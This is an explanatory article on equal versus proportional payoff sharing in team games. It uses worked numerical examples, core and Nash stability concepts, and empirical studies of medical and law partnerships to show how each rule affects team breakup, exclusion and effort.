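# Equal and proportional payoff sharing in team games, and how each affects team stability

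## Team games, sharing rules and what makes a team stable

In a team game, several members contribute to a joint payoff and then divide it among themselves. Partners in a law firm do this, as do fishermen who pool their catch. The two simplest rules are equal sharing, which gives every member the same share, and proportional sharing, which gives each member a share in proportion to what she contributed. Economists and game theorists have compared these rules since the 1960s because the choice between them affects who wants to leave, whom the others would prefer to exclude, and how much each member contributes.

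A member's contribution, x, is whatever she puts in, such as effort, money or skill. The members' contributions add up to X, and the output function f(X) gives the team's joint payoff. Any group smaller than the whole team is a subteam, and its stand-alone value is what it could produce without the rest. In the simplest case, a subteam that leaves takes its own contributions and uses the same output function, so a subteam of three members who each contribute 2 has a stand-alone value of f(6).

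If f has increasing returns, output per unit of contribution rises as the total contribution X grows. For example, when f(X) = X^1.5, doubling X multiplies output by 2.83. If f has diminishing returns, output per unit falls as X grows, so when f(X) = √X, doubling X multiplies output by only 1.41. The output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in total contribution. For f(X) = X^β it is β, so it is 1.5 and 0.5 for these two functions. The usual explanation of increasing returns is specialisation, since fifteen workers can divide up a job that a lone worker must do whole. HET Website's *Returns to Scale*, a reference page on economic theory, adds a geometric example, in which doubling the steel used for an oil pipe of fixed length doubles its circumference and quadruples the oil it holds.

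### The rules, and a team of four

Under equal sharing, each of n members receives f(X)/n. Castañeda Álvarez (2021), in *Coalition Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, points out that this rule is easy to design and run. Law partners and groups of fishermen often use it even when some of them are better at the work than others. Under proportional sharing, a member who contributed x receives (x/X)·f(X), so the team must know x. The economist Kalle Moene, in the lecture notes *Needs vs Performance*, describes equal sharing as distribution "according to needs" and proportional sharing as distribution "according to work".

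Mixed sharing puts a weight γ on the proportional rule and the remainder on the equal one, so that a member receives

γ·(x/X)·f(X) + (1 − γ)·f(X)/n.

The rule is equal sharing at γ = 0 and proportional sharing at γ = 1. *On surplus-sharing in partnerships* (2016) reports that investment and professional partnerships commonly make such agreements, dividing a fixed fraction of the surplus equally and the rest in proportion to contribution.

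If four members contribute 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the output function is X^1.5, their total contribution X is 16 and the team earns 64.

| Member | Contributes | Could earn alone | Equal sharing | Mixed, γ = ½ | Proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong member | 10 | 31.6 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| Each weak member | 2 | 2.8 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

The strong member leaves under equal sharing because her share of 16 is about half of what she could make alone. She stays under proportional sharing. An even mix of the two rules gives her almost enough to stay, but not quite. The weak members would each get 16 under equal sharing if she stayed, but without her the three of them produce only 14.7 together, or 4.9 each. That is less than the 8 each would get under proportional sharing.

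The four should work together, since they make 64 as a team and would make only 40.1 in total separately. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) describes how increasing returns draw people into large groups while differences between them push them toward small ones. In this team, the differences cause a breakup only through the sharing rule. The same four people stay together when one gets 40 and the others get 8 each, but break up when each gets 16.

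The team cannot give each member the full amount she adds. Without the strong member, output would drop from 64 to 14.7, so she adds 49.3. Without one of the three weak members, it would drop to 52.4, so each of them adds 11.6. These four amounts total about 84, but the team has only 64 to share. Under increasing returns, each member makes the others more productive, so the same gain is counted in several members' contributions. The team therefore needs another rule for dividing the payoff.

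### Where the question came from

Economists in several fields have studied this problem for different kinds of team. Amartya Sen (1966), in "Labour Allocation in a Cooperative Enterprise", showed that a particular mix of the two rules is efficient in a cooperative if all members are identical. Beviá and Corchón (2007), in *Cooperative Production and Efficiency*, regard that condition as essential to his result. Farrell and Scotchmer (1988), in *Partnerships*, defined a partnership as a coalition that divides its output equally, and asked which partnerships form when people of unequal ability can choose their partners. Robert Axtell (1999), in *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents*, simulated people who join, leave and found equal-sharing firms. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, extended the theory to mixed sharing and to teams of software agents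 that bid together for quantity discounts. Peterson (2009), in *Cooperation in Subset Team Games*, then used much of that set-up to ask when a subteam gains from the presence of the others.

Notation varies between works. Axtell uses α for the weight on the proportional part, the same as γ, while Moene uses α for the weight on the equal part.

More seriously, the games differ, so a result proved for one need not carry over to another. Farrell and Scotchmer treat a member's ability as fixed, and in their model the advantage of size depends on the number of members, not on their total contribution. In Axtell's model, each member has an endowment, chooses how much of it to put into the team, and values the part they keep. The team of 10, 2, 2 and 2 has fixed contributions, as in *Partnerships*, but its gains from size come from total contribution, as in Axtell's model.

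### Three meanings of "stable"

Peterson and Axtell mean different things by "stable". In a team above Peterson's size limit, at least one member would earn more by leaving, whereas in a team above Axtell's, members' contributions keep changing. A team can have either problem without the other. The difference is easy to miss because both papers plot a maximum stable team size, and Peterson says his analysis gives the "same conclusion" as Axtell's about equal and mixed sharing.

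The core is the set of divisions under which no subteam gains by leaving, because none could produce more alone than its members receive in the team. Di Luca, Izquierdo and Rafels, in *The proportional distribution in a cooperative model with external opportunities*, write this condition as x(S) ≥ v(S) for every subteam S, where x(S) is its members' total payment and v(S) is what the subteam could produce alone. The payments must also add up to exactly what the whole team earns.

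A team of four has fourteen subteams, but since the weak members are interchangeable there are only six kinds to check. Under proportional sharing, every subteam receives more than it could produce on its own. The margin is smallest for the strong member with two weak ones, who receive 56 and could produce 52.4. Under equal sharing, every subteam that contains the strong member receives less than it could produce. She receives 16 but could produce 31.6 alone, she and one weak member receive 32 but could produce 41.6, and she and two weak members receive 48 but could produce 52.4. The core usually contains more than one division. If the three weak members all receive the same amount, any payment to the strong member between 31.6 and 49.3 keeps the team together, so equal sharing is outside the core here and the proportional payment of 40 is one of many inside it.

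Definitions of stability differ in how a subteam that leaves may share its output. In the standard definition, its members can split the output however they please. In much of the work on partnerships, the same sharing rule binds every team that might form. *Solidarity to achieve stability* (2023) describes each person as working out what she would receive under the rule in each possible team and ranking the teams accordingly. Under purely equal or purely proportional sharing, this difference does not affect whether the whole team survives. If a subteam could produce more than its members now receive in total under equal sharing, its output per head is higher than the whole team's, so an equal split among the leavers makes every one of them better off. The same argument works for proportional sharing, with output per unit contributed in place of output per head. It fails for mixed sharing,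 where a subteam can gain in total but leave one of its own members worse off if it must keep the rule.

**Members keep contributing.** The core takes contributions as given. A different concept, the Nash equilibrium, addresses whether members will keep making them. It is a set of contributions at which no member can do better by changing only her own contribution.

Suppose four equal members contribute 4 each. The total is again 16, output is 64, and both rules give everyone 16. No subteam can do as well, since a single member would make 8 alone and even three together would make only 13.9 each. The division is therefore in the core under either rule. But the rules give members different incentives to contribute. Suppose each unit of contribution takes effort worth 3 to the person who supplies it. If one member withdraws a unit, output falls from 64 to 58.1. Under equal sharing, she loses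 only 1.5 and saves 3, so she free-rides, contributing less because the others bear most of the loss. Under proportional sharing, the same withdrawal would reduce her payoff by 4.4, more than the 3 she saves, so she leaves the unit in.

**Contributions return to equilibrium after a disturbance.** An equilibrium may exist even if the members never stay at it. In Axtell's model, each member assumes the others will contribute what they did in the last period and chooses her best reply. Because a member typically contributes less when the others contribute more, mistakes can compound from one period to the next.

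Suppose a team has four members, and each cuts her contribution by 0.2 for every extra unit that the other three supply between them. If all four contribute 1 unit more than the equilibrium amount, each sees 3 surplus units from her colleagues and drops to 0.6 below equilibrium. In the next round they all respond to the shortfall by rising to 0.36 above it, and the swings die away. If each member instead cuts by 0.5 per unit, the same disturbance sends everyone to 1.5 below, then 2.25 above, and the swings grow. For n identical members with response s, the disturbance fades only if (n − 1)·s is less than 1. Size alone can therefore destabilise a team, since a response of 0.2 is stable among four people but not among seven. Axtell's limit on team size under mixed sharing is of this kind, and it doesn't depend on any member having a better offer elsewhere.

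The test assumes that all members adjust their contributions at once. If the four members with a response of 0.5 took turns instead, each reacting to the others' current contributions, their contributions would settle. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence that a team will break up than failing the core condition, which means that some members could get more money by leaving.

### Why diminishing returns defeat every rule when exit is free

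With f(X) = √X, two members who contribute 1 each make 1.41 together, while each would make 1 alone. Equal and proportional sharing both give each member 0.71, so both would rather leave. No other sharing rule can keep them both, because the team must give one member at least 1 to keep her, which leaves at most 0.41 for the other.

The argument holds for any number of members and any output function with diminishing returns throughout. Output per unit of input is higher for a lone member than for the team, so her stand-alone value f(x) exceeds her proportional share, (x/X)·f(X). The proportional shares of all members sum to f(X), so their stand-alone values sum to more than f(X). However the team divides its payoff, at least one member gets less than she could make alone, so the core is empty.

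That argument assumes that leavers can take the output function with them, and often they can't. HET Website argues that true diminishing returns are hard to find, because a producer who faced them could split one factory into several smaller copies and do better. Apparent diminishing returns usually come from a fixed input that nobody has scaled up. For example, adding boats to the North Sea reduces the catch per boat because the sea doesn't grow with the fleet. A crew that leaves its fleet still has to share the same sea with the other boats, so its stand-alone value is well below f(x).

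Sharing rules are still studied under diminishing returns, even though diminishing returns empty the core. Beviá and Corchón, for instance, assume that the members own a technology in common and that output may flatten as labour increases. Their model has no exit, and the sharing rule matters because it affects how hard members work.

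## The case for proportional sharing

When returns do not diminish, proportional sharing gives every member at least what she could earn alone. Her payoff is her contribution x multiplied by f(X)/X, the team's output per unit contributed. A partner can lower her payoff only by lowering output per unit, but under increasing returns, each extra unit contributed raises output per unit.

In the team of 10, 2, 2 and 2 with f(X) = X^1.5, output per unit is √X. The strong member earns 31.6 alone, 34.6 with one weak member, 37.4 with two and 40 with three. The first weak member to join would earn 2.8 alone, but she receives 6.9 when she joins, 7.5 after the second joins and 8 after the third.

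Castañeda Álvarez argues that equal sharing makes able members subsidise less able partners, so they form teams that are too small and too alike. Proportional sharing removes this subsidy, so able members have no reason to exclude less able ones. In her model, each member's payoff is their own ability multiplied by a factor that grows with team size, so members don't care how able their partners are. Everyone earns the most when they all work together, so a single team is the only stable arrangement. She counts an arrangement as stable unless some alternative would make more people better off than worse off. If teams are limited to four people, ten people form two teams of four and one of two, with any mix of abilities in each.

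That indifference depends on her assumption that the advantage of size comes from headcount. If it comes from total contribution instead, a strong member gains from a weak partner but gains more from a strong one. For a member contributing 10, a partner who also contributes 10 raises the payoff from 31.6 to 44.7, while a partner contributing 2 raises it only to 34.6. If the team has room for only one more person, the weak candidate may still lose out.

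### Peterson's subset team game

Peterson offers a more general way to measure what members do for one another. A standard cooperative game assigns one number to each subset of players, its stand-alone value. Peterson wanted a theory that would also fit people who often put a group's interest ahead of their own, such as soldiers and Wikipedia's volunteer writers, so in his subset team game each subset of players places its own value on each outcome.

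The game consists of the players, the possible outcomes, a function that gives the outcome each subset would bring about by working together, and a utility function for every subset. Write u_B(S) for the value that subset B places on the outcome when the members of S work together. Now suppose that subset A joins subset B, and write A∪B for the two combined. The marginal contribution of A is

m = u_{A∪B}(A∪B) − u_B(B),

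which is the value of the joint outcome to everyone in it, minus the value to B of working without A. Peterson splits this into an altruistic part, a, and a competitive part, c:

a = u_B(A∪B) − u_B(B)

c = u_{A∪B}(A∪B) − u_B(A∪B)

The altruistic part measures how much better off B is with A than without, from B's point of view. The competitive part compares two valuations of the same outcome and measures how much including A adds to the valuation. The two parts add up to m because u_B(A∪B) cancels. Their names describe effects rather than motives, so even a completely selfish member makes a positive altruistic contribution whenever the others do better with her.

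The split is easiest to see when each subset values only the money its members receive. The competitive part is then what A receives, and the altruistic part is the change in what B receives. In the team of four, with one member joining the other three, the numbers are:

| Who joins | Marginal contribution | Altruistic + competitive, proportional sharing | Altruistic + competitive, equal sharing |
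|---|---|---|---|
| Strong member | 49.3 | 9.3 + 40 | 33.3 + 16 |
| One weak member | 11.6 | 3.6 + 8 | −4.4 + 16 |

Here a newcomer's marginal contribution depends only on output, so the sharing rule does not affect it. The rule determines how that contribution is split between the newcomer and the rest of the team.

Peterson plots each subset as a point on a plane he calls cooperation space, with the altruistic part on the horizontal axis and the competitive part on the vertical. A subset in the upper right adds value and leaves the others better off. If a subset A is in the upper left, its altruistic part is negative, which means the other members, B, would do better on their own (u_B(A∪B) < u_B(B)). They have a reason to leave or push A out, which Peterson takes as a sign that the team may break up. Total value can still be higher with A than without, as it is for the weak member under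 equal sharing. A breakup would then lower total value, even though some members would prefer it.

Points in the lower half of the plane have a negative competitive part. This would mean that B alone values the joint outcome more than A and B together do, and Peterson excludes such games as not "sensible". He calls a game fully cooperative if the altruistic parts are zero or positive for every pair of subsets that share no members.

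Peterson illustrates the measures with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Peterson treats mutual cooperation as working together and mutual defection as working apart. Each player then gets 2 in the team and 1 outside it, so each player's altruistic part is 2 − 1 = 1. The team's total is 4, so each player's competitive part is 4 − 2 = 2. Both parts are positive, so Peterson concludes that conditions favour teamwork.

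This does not solve the dilemma. A player whose partner cooperates can still get 3 by defecting, and Peterson acknowledges that an individual may gain this way. The altruistic part measures whether players are better off in the team than apart, but the dilemma arises because a player can stay in the team and stop doing her share. Peterson's framework has the same gap when he applies it to sharing rules.

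### Why proportional shares pass the test

Peterson's payoff model follows Axtell's, so a subset values both its payment and the resources that its members keep in reserve. If p_B(S) is the payment B receives when the members of S work together, and r_B is what B keeps back, then

u_B(S) = p_B(S)^θ · r_B^(1−θ).

The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on payment. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas utility. It gives a low value to outcomes with a lot of one good and very little of the other.

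Peterson proves that in this model the competitive part is never negative, and that the game is fully cooperative exactly when p_B(A∪B) ≥ p_B(B) for all A and B. The first claim holds because A and B together have at least as much payment and at least as much in reserve as B has. For the second, B's reserves are the same whether or not A joins, so they factor out:

a = [p_B(A∪B)^θ − p_B(B)^θ] · r_B^(1−θ).

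The altruistic part therefore has the same sign as the change in B's payment, provided B keeps something in reserve. Otherwise, B's utility is zero in both cases. How members weigh money against reserves does not affect this sign. A team is fully cooperative if no subset of its members would receive less in it, or in any smaller team, than the subset could make on its own.

Proportional sharing passes this test whenever f(X)/X never falls as X grows. Let X_B be the total contribution of B, and X_S that of any team S that contains B. Working alone, B divides its whole output, f(X_B). In the team it receives

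p_B(S) = X_B · f(X_S)/X_S ≥ X_B · f(X_B)/X_B = f(X_B).

The inequality holds because X_S is at least as large as X_B and output per unit does not fall between them.

The same inequality proves that the proportional division is in the core. If S is the whole team, the inequality means that every subteam B receives at least its stand-alone value. The payoffs also add up to the team's whole output, so the division meets both conditions for the core.

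For a smooth output function, Peterson restates the requirement as f′(X) ≥ f(X)/X, meaning that the next unit of contribution yields at least as much as the average unit. Equivalently, the elasticity of output must be at least 1. When it is exactly 1, returns are constant, so each member receives what she could make alone and has no reason to stay or leave. If output per unit is lower at one total contribution than at a smaller one, some team fails the requirement. For example, if B contributes the smaller total and A contributes the difference, B receives less when A joins.

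Output per unit must not fall as a team grows, but each newcomer need not add more than the last. Di Luca and colleagues describe investors who earn 20% on a joint investment below 500 and 30% on 500 or more. A partner with 200 adds 90 to the earnings of an investor with 300, because together they reach the threshold. The same partner adds only 60 to a team that already has 500. Proportional shares remain in the core in both cases because the average return never falls.

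### Admitting new members

Peterson's condition compares the total a subset of players receives with what that subset could make alone. He reads it as saying that each player's payoff rises as the pool of resources grows, but it doesn't guarantee this, because one member's payoff may fall while the others' rise by more.

Suppose members who contribute 10, 2 and 2 work together and produce 52.4, of which the strong member receives 40. A fourth member, who also contributes 2, joins. Output rises to 64, and the team now pays the strong member 35 and the others 9.7 each. Each division is in the core for its team, and the three founders together receive more than before. But the strong member receives 5 less and would have voted against the newcomer.

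Proportional sharing rules this out. It keeps the ratio between any two members' payments fixed, so if the founders gain as a group, each of them gains. Game theorists call a set of payments with this property, specified for every possible team, a population monotonic allocation scheme. Giménez-Gómez, Sudhölter and Vilella (2023), in *Average monotonic cooperative games with nontransferable utility*, prove that proportional sharing yields such a scheme even when members cannot pay one another money. Their proof assumes only that if a team can give each member some amount per unit of contribution, every larger team containing it can do the same. In one of their examples, a bank pays a higher interest rate on larger deposits, so savers have a reason to pool their money and divide the interest in proportion to their deposits.

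The property matters most for teams that expect to grow. In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) study pools through which insurers or governments share losses from disasters. Pooling lowers the total cost of risk, and one of their rules divides the saving in proportion to the risk each member brings. Founders can write this rule into the pool's contract without knowing who will join later. But Blier-Wong and Lauzier also show that the rule protects existing members only under certain conditions on how the members' losses are related.

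Under equal sharing, a new member can increase the group's total saving but leave the existing members with less. Suppose two members face independent losses, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the cost of a risk is its standard deviation. Their costs total 20 separately but only 14.1 when pooled, so each saves 2.9. A third member then joins, whose losses always equal the first member's. The three members' costs would total 30 separately and 22.4 when pooled, a saving of 7.6, or 2.5 each.

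The newcomer adds as much risk as each founder but less diversification. This problem can't arise in Peterson's model, because output depends only on the sum of the members' contributions. Real teams are often more like the risk pool. A fourth goalkeeper may be as skilled as the other three and still add little, and if the club pays in proportion to skill, his pay comes out of the other players' shares. The proof supports sharing in proportion to a measure of contribution only if output per unit of that measure doesn't fall as members join.

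### Other divisions in the core

The core usually contains many divisions besides the proportional one. Di Luca and colleagues take three investors with 100, 100 and 300, who together earn a 30% return, or 150. The proportional division is 30, 30 and 90. But all three are needed to reach 500, so each can threaten to lower the return to 20% by leaving. Without one of the small investors, the other two would earn 80, so a core division can pay that investor as much as 70.

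Members lose this leverage when the team can replace them. Di Luca and colleagues prove that, under increasing returns, the proportional division is the only one in the core if and only if the team would earn the same average return after losing any single member. Suppose a second investor with 300 joins the three. The four have 800, and at least 500 remains whoever leaves, so the return is 30% with or without any one of them. Each investor therefore adds 30% of her own stake to the team's earnings, and no core division can pay her more than she adds. These maximum payments sum to the team's total earnings of 240, so each investor must receive her maximum, which is her proportional share.

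The case for proportional sharing is stronger for large teams of replaceable members than for small teams in which everyone is essential, because any other division of the large team's payoff gives someone a reason to leave. Proportional sharing is only one of several divisions that can work in the small team, so its supporters need a further argument for preferring it.

One such argument is that any increase in any member's contribution raises everybody's pay, because a larger X raises output per unit, f(X)/X. If one of the weak members in the team of four raises her contribution from 2 to 4, total contribution becomes 18 and output per unit rises from 4 to 4.24. Her pay rises from 8 to 17, the strong member's from 40 to 42.4, and that of each other weak member from 8 to 8.5.

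Other core divisions may lack this property. Izquierdo Aznar and Rafels, in *The incentive core in co-investment problems*, look for the core divisions under which members who raise their contributions gain and the others do not lose. Izquierdo and Rafels (2020), in *Core Allocations in Co-investment Problems*, ask which core divisions would remain acceptable after such increases, and identify conditions that leave only the proportional one. Di Luca, Izquierdo Aznar and Rafels (2013), in *Remarks on the proportional distribution in increasing return to scale problems*, show that under increasing average returns, proportional sharing is the only rule that always selects a core division, responds in the right direction to larger contributions, and meets a consistency requirement called core-invariance. A team that does not plan to change its contributions can reasonably care less about how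 the rule responds to larger ones.

### What happens when contributions can change

The proof compares payments while holding everyone's contribution fixed, but in practice a member may contribute less once she has partners. A single member can still do at least as well in the team as she would alone, even if her partners free-ride. Whatever they contribute, she can put in the amount she would have chosen alone, keep the same reserves and receive at least the same pay.

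Still, under proportional sharing members contribute less than would be best for all of them. Axtell works out the case where f(X) = X² and identical members put equal weight on their pay and on the part of their endowment they keep. A person working alone contributes two thirds of her endowment. In a team of four she contributes five ninths, and in a very large team about half. All the members would be better off if everyone contributed two thirds, but from that point each gains by cutting back, because part of the output from her last unit goes to the others. The team is still stable in the sense that nobody wants to leave and contributions settle down.

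Peterson also plots what happens when a self-interested subset of the team chooses its own contribution. The plots use a power function for output and selected values for preferences, team size and the mix of equal and proportional sharing. In them, the value the subset adds to the team grows as the rule moves towards proportional sharing. Near equal sharing, the subset gains most from "cheating" when the other members contribute almost everything they have. Peterson finds proportional sharing generally more stable, but equal sharing does better when the others contribute little.

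Peterson observes these patterns in graphs of chosen cases but does not prove that they hold for other output functions or preferences. The exception arises because light contributors who share equally with a subset that contributes heavily receive output they did little to produce, which appears in cooperation space as a large altruistic part. The plots therefore show that the light contributors want to keep the heavy ones, but not whether the heavy ones want to stay.

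### Returns, outside offers and measurement

If output per unit rises only up to a point, proportional sharing no longer keeps every team stable, but members still agree on the best size. Suppose output per unit peaks at a total contribution of 16. Each member's pay is a fixed multiple of output per unit, so everyone in a team of that size earns most at 16 and opposes further growth. Castañeda Álvarez connects this agreement to Pycia's general result from 2012 that a sharing rule guarantees stable teams only if any two people rank the teams that contain both of them in the same order. Proportional and equal sharing both meet this condition, so the condition gives no reason to choose between them.

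Outside partners pose a more serious difficulty, because the core only rules out gains that subteams could make by themselves. Di Luca and colleagues add an outsider with 200 to their three investors. The investor with 300 can now reach the 500 threshold without her two small partners, and she and the outsider would make 150 together. If she kept 100 and gave the outsider 50, both would be better off, since she now receives 90 and the outsider can earn 40 alone.

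To judge such threats, the three economists use the bargaining set, which contains the divisions where every objection by one member against another can be met with a valid counter-offer. The small investors have no counter-offer here, because any team either could form without the large investor would earn too little to match what its members already stand to get. The only division in the bargaining set pays the small investors 20 each, what they could earn alone, and gives the large investor 110. The outsider's presence gives the large investor the whole gain from teamwork, even though the outsider never joins.

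Proportional sharing remains stable in their model if the outsider could replace any one member without changing the average return. In the example, she can replace either small investor, since the team would then have 600 and still earn 30%, but replacing the large investor would leave the team with only 400 and change the return. The argument that strong members are content with proportional pay therefore assumes that they have no better partners elsewhere. A strong member whom other teams are trying to recruit may demand more than her proportional share, and the core proof does not show why she shouldn't.

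Proportional sharing also requires the team to know what each member contributed. Axtell considers purely proportional pay a very special case because most teams cannot assess individual contributions accurately and promptly. A football club, for example, can count each player's goals but cannot work out how much each player contributed to its wins. Peterson, following Axtell, calls proportional payoffs "ideal but somewhat impractical" and suggests real teams might work with estimates.

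The more strongly returns increase, the less accurately the team needs to measure contributions. The strong member in the team of four stays as long as she receives at least 49.4% of the output. If the team measured the weak members correctly, it could record her contribution of 10 as only 5.9 and still keep her. Under constant returns, any underestimate of her contribution leaves her with less than she could make alone.

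## The case for equal sharing

Equal sharing often fails to keep a whole team together, but Farrell and Scotchmer proved that people who share equally can always sort themselves into teams that nobody wants to leave. The main objection to equal sharing comes from the same model.

Each person in the model contributes a fixed ability to her team. A team's output is the sum of its members' abilities multiplied by a size factor, t, which rises with the number of members. Under equal sharing, each member's pay is the size factor multiplied by the team's average ability. A newcomer raises the size factor but lowers the average if she is weaker than the others.

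Suppose four people have abilities of 10, 6, 5 and 1, and the size factor is 1 for someone working alone, 1.5 for a pair, 1.8 for three people and 2 for four. The most able person earns 10 alone. She earns 12 with the person of ability 6, and when the person of ability 5 joins them, each earns 12.6. If the fourth person also joined, average ability would fall from 7 to 5.5 and everyone would earn 11. The other three therefore keep the fourth person out, and she works alone and earns 1.

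### Why a stable arrangement always exists

A partition is a division of people into separate teams. It is stable if no group could form a new team in which every member would earn more.

Members of an equal-sharing team all get the same pay, so they agree on how good the team is. Four people can form fifteen different teams, counting one person working alone as a team, and one list can rank all fifteen by pay per member. Castañeda Álvarez explains how the stable partition follows from this list. The best team forms first, since none of its members can earn more in another team. The best team among the remaining people forms next, and so on until nobody is left.

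No group of players can all gain by leaving their teams to form a new one. Suppose some players plan a new team, and consider a member whose current team formed earliest. Just before that team formed, everyone in the planned team was still free, so the planned team could have formed then. It would not have given her a higher payoff than the team she joined, so she has no reason to switch.

The stable partition is also unique unless two possible teams would give their members exactly the same payoff. Any partition that splits up the best team is unstable, because that team's members would leave their current teams to form it. The same reasoning then applies to the best team that the remaining people can form. A tie would occur if the third person's ability were 4 instead of 5, because the two most able people would then get 12 with or without her. But the slightest change in any of their abilities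 would break the tie, so economists call the partition "generically" unique.

Under some sharing rules, a stable partition may not exist. Suppose three people can work only in pairs, and A prefers B as a partner, B prefers C, and C prefers A. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather work with the person left out, who would accept. Equal sharing prevents such cycles because both members of a pair get the same payoff. Proportional sharing, which also meets Pycia's condition, prevents them too.

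### What exclusion costs

The table compares the stable teams under equal sharing with two ways of paying the whole team.

| Ability | Equal sharing, fourth person excluded | Equal sharing, all four together | Proportional sharing, all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 | 11 | 20 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 38.8 | 44 | 44 |

The main objection to equal sharing is that it loses output, in this case 5.2, or about 12% of what the four could produce. Proportional sharing would keep all four in one team, because each would get twice her own ability and no smaller team has a size factor above 1.8.

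The waste occurs because the team must pay the newcomer the same as everyone else. She would add 6.2 to the team's output and can make only 1 alone, so the three partners could hire her at any wage in between and everyone would gain. Law firm partners do something similar when they employ salaried associates. Hiring her on a wage keeps equal sharing among the partners but abandons it for the team as a whole.

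Proportional sharing produces more in total, but two of the four people would lose by switching to it. The payoff for the person of ability 6 would drop from 12.6 to 12, and for the person of ability 5 from 12.6 to 10. Both benefit from sharing equally with someone much more able, so they would have good reason to vote against the change.

The size of the loss depends on how much people differ relative to their average ability. If all four were 90 points abler, their abilities would be 100, 96, 95 and 91, with the same gaps as before. But under equal sharing each would get 191 in a team of four and at most 174.6 in a team of three, so they would all stay together and nothing would be lost. Farrell and Scotchmer find that abler people form larger teams when abilities are evenly spread. This is because the weakest member of an able team is proportionally only slightly below the team's average.

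The loss can also disappear in a large population. Suppose there are two people of each ability in the original example, and the size factor stays at 2 for teams larger than four. The two 10s team up with the two 6s and get 16 each, the two 5s form a pair, and the two 1s form another. Total output is 82 out of a possible 88. With four people of each ability, everyone can team up with three others of the same ability, and equal sharing produces as much as any other rule could.

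Castañeda Álvarez considers capping team size at that of the largest team that forms under equal sharing. She proves that proportional sharing still produces at least as much as equal sharing if the cap divides the population evenly. In the population of eight, the cap would be four, and proportional sharing would lead to two teams of four and an output of 88.

*An Empirical Analysis of Share Contracting in Heterogeneous Groups* (Hackett, 1992) tested these predictions with a 1986 survey of 1,264 American medical groups. Physicians in different specialities bring in very different amounts. In 1987, surgeons averaged about $75 an hour in net income and paediatricians about $34. As the theory predicts, equal sharing was more common in single-speciality groups (36%) than in multispeciality groups (4%). Among the multispeciality groups, those that tied some pay to productivity had nearly twice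 as many physicians as those that shared equally, although only 20 of the 506 groups shared equally.

Hackett found no such difference among single-speciality groups. Those that shared equally were slightly larger, averaging 7.4 physicians against 6.6, but this gap disappeared when he left out radiologists and pathologists, who tend to share equally and work in large groups. The United States has many physicians in each speciality, so a radiologist who wants equally productive partners can probably find them. However, the groups chose their own rules, so equal sharing may not be the reason the multispeciality groups were small. Physicians in small groups may find it easier to agree on an equal split.

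Equal sharing can also be useful because it makes partners selective about whom they admit. The owner of an ordinary firm hires anyone whose work adds more to revenue than their wage, while equal-sharing partners admit only people who raise the average profit per partner. The economists Levin and Tadelis use this difference to explain why partnerships are common in law, medicine and consulting, where clients find quality hard to judge. Owners are tempted to hire weak staff because clients will not notice at once, but partners are less tempted because they would have to share their profits equally with a weak colleague.

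### Contributions are expensive to measure

A team that shares equally does not need to measure its members' contributions. In the example, proportional sharing would add only 5.2 to total output, so if measurement used up more than that, the equal-sharing teams would have more left to divide.

The members may disagree about whether measurement is worthwhile. If they paid for it out of output before dividing the rest proportionally, the ablest member would still prefer proportional sharing until the cost reached about 16, three times what the team gains from it. The members with abilities of 6 and 5 would object even if measurement were free. Castañeda Álvarez adds that equal sharing may discourage rent-seeking, or spending effort on getting a larger share instead of producing more. When shares are equal, a member can't increase hers by arguing that her work was more valuable.

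Equal sharing doesn't prevent every argument about pay, since an able member can object to the rule itself. Hackett cites earlier writers on medical management who held that disputes over dividing income broke up more medical groups than all other causes combined. One of his sources blames the disparity in what different specialities earn, which an equal split doesn't reduce.

A measure that is easy to obtain can also reward the wrong thing. In most of Hackett's groups, "productivity" meant the fees a physician charged or collected. When a family doctor recognises a serious illness and refers the patient to a surgeon in the same group, most of the fee goes on the surgeon's record. The family doctor therefore gains from keeping the patient in the group if it shares at least some income equally, but not if it pays entirely by fees. *Heterogeneity and Share Contracting in Medical Group Practices*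 (Hackett, 1995) gives internal referral as one reason to share part of a group's income equally. Hackett's earlier paper also describes a less attractive side of internal referral, in which physicians keep well-insured patients for their own group and send the others elsewhere.

The measurement argument for equal sharing is strongest where members help one another in ways that nobody records. It is much weaker for a fishing crew that can weigh each member's catch, or for investors who contribute money.

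### Equal shares as insurance

Suppose each of four partners earns 100 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, that the two are equally likely, and that each partner's earnings are independent of the others'. A partner who keeps her own earnings gets 20 in half of all years. If the four split their earnings equally, she still averages 60 a year but gets as little as 20 only when all of them have a bad year, which happens one year in sixteen. Pooling gives no such protection when their earnings fall together, as when one recession hits all four.

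Lang and Gordon (1995), in *Partnerships as Insurance Devices*, model partnerships as mutual insurance of this kind, protecting members against shocks to their human capital, the skills and knowledge from which they earn a living. But a partner who keeps only a fraction of what she earns for the firm will work less hard. Their model predicts that partners in larger firms keep a smaller share of their own proceeds, and data on law partners confirmed this.

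Proportional sharing can also insure members against some kinds of luck. If partners divide profits by hours worked, a partner who works long hours all year but loses her cases still gets a full share. But if bad luck reduces her contribution, as when she falls ill or demand for her speciality falls, her share shrinks under proportional sharing and stays the same under equal sharing.

Equal sharing insures people against having low ability only if they can't leave once they know their abilities. Suppose the four people in the example agree to work together before learning who will have which ability. Under equal sharing, each would get 11 if the team stayed together. Under proportional sharing, each would have an equal chance of getting 20, 12, 10 or 2, which also averages 11, so anyone who dislikes risk would choose the equal split. But if nothing holds members to the agreement, the three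 ablest can leave once the abilities are known and earn 12.6 each. The fourth would then get 1, less than the 2 she could have had under proportional sharing.

Studies of medical groups suggest that partners value the insurance. *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships* (Gaynor and Gertler, 1995) found that more risk-averse physicians chose pay arrangements that shared more revenue, and that physicians who shared more revenue worked significantly less. An earlier version, *Moral Hazard in Partnerships* (Gaynor and Gertler, 1990), compared the most and least risk-averse physicians in the sample and put the premium associated with risk aversion, the price of a steadier income, at almost 11% of gross income.

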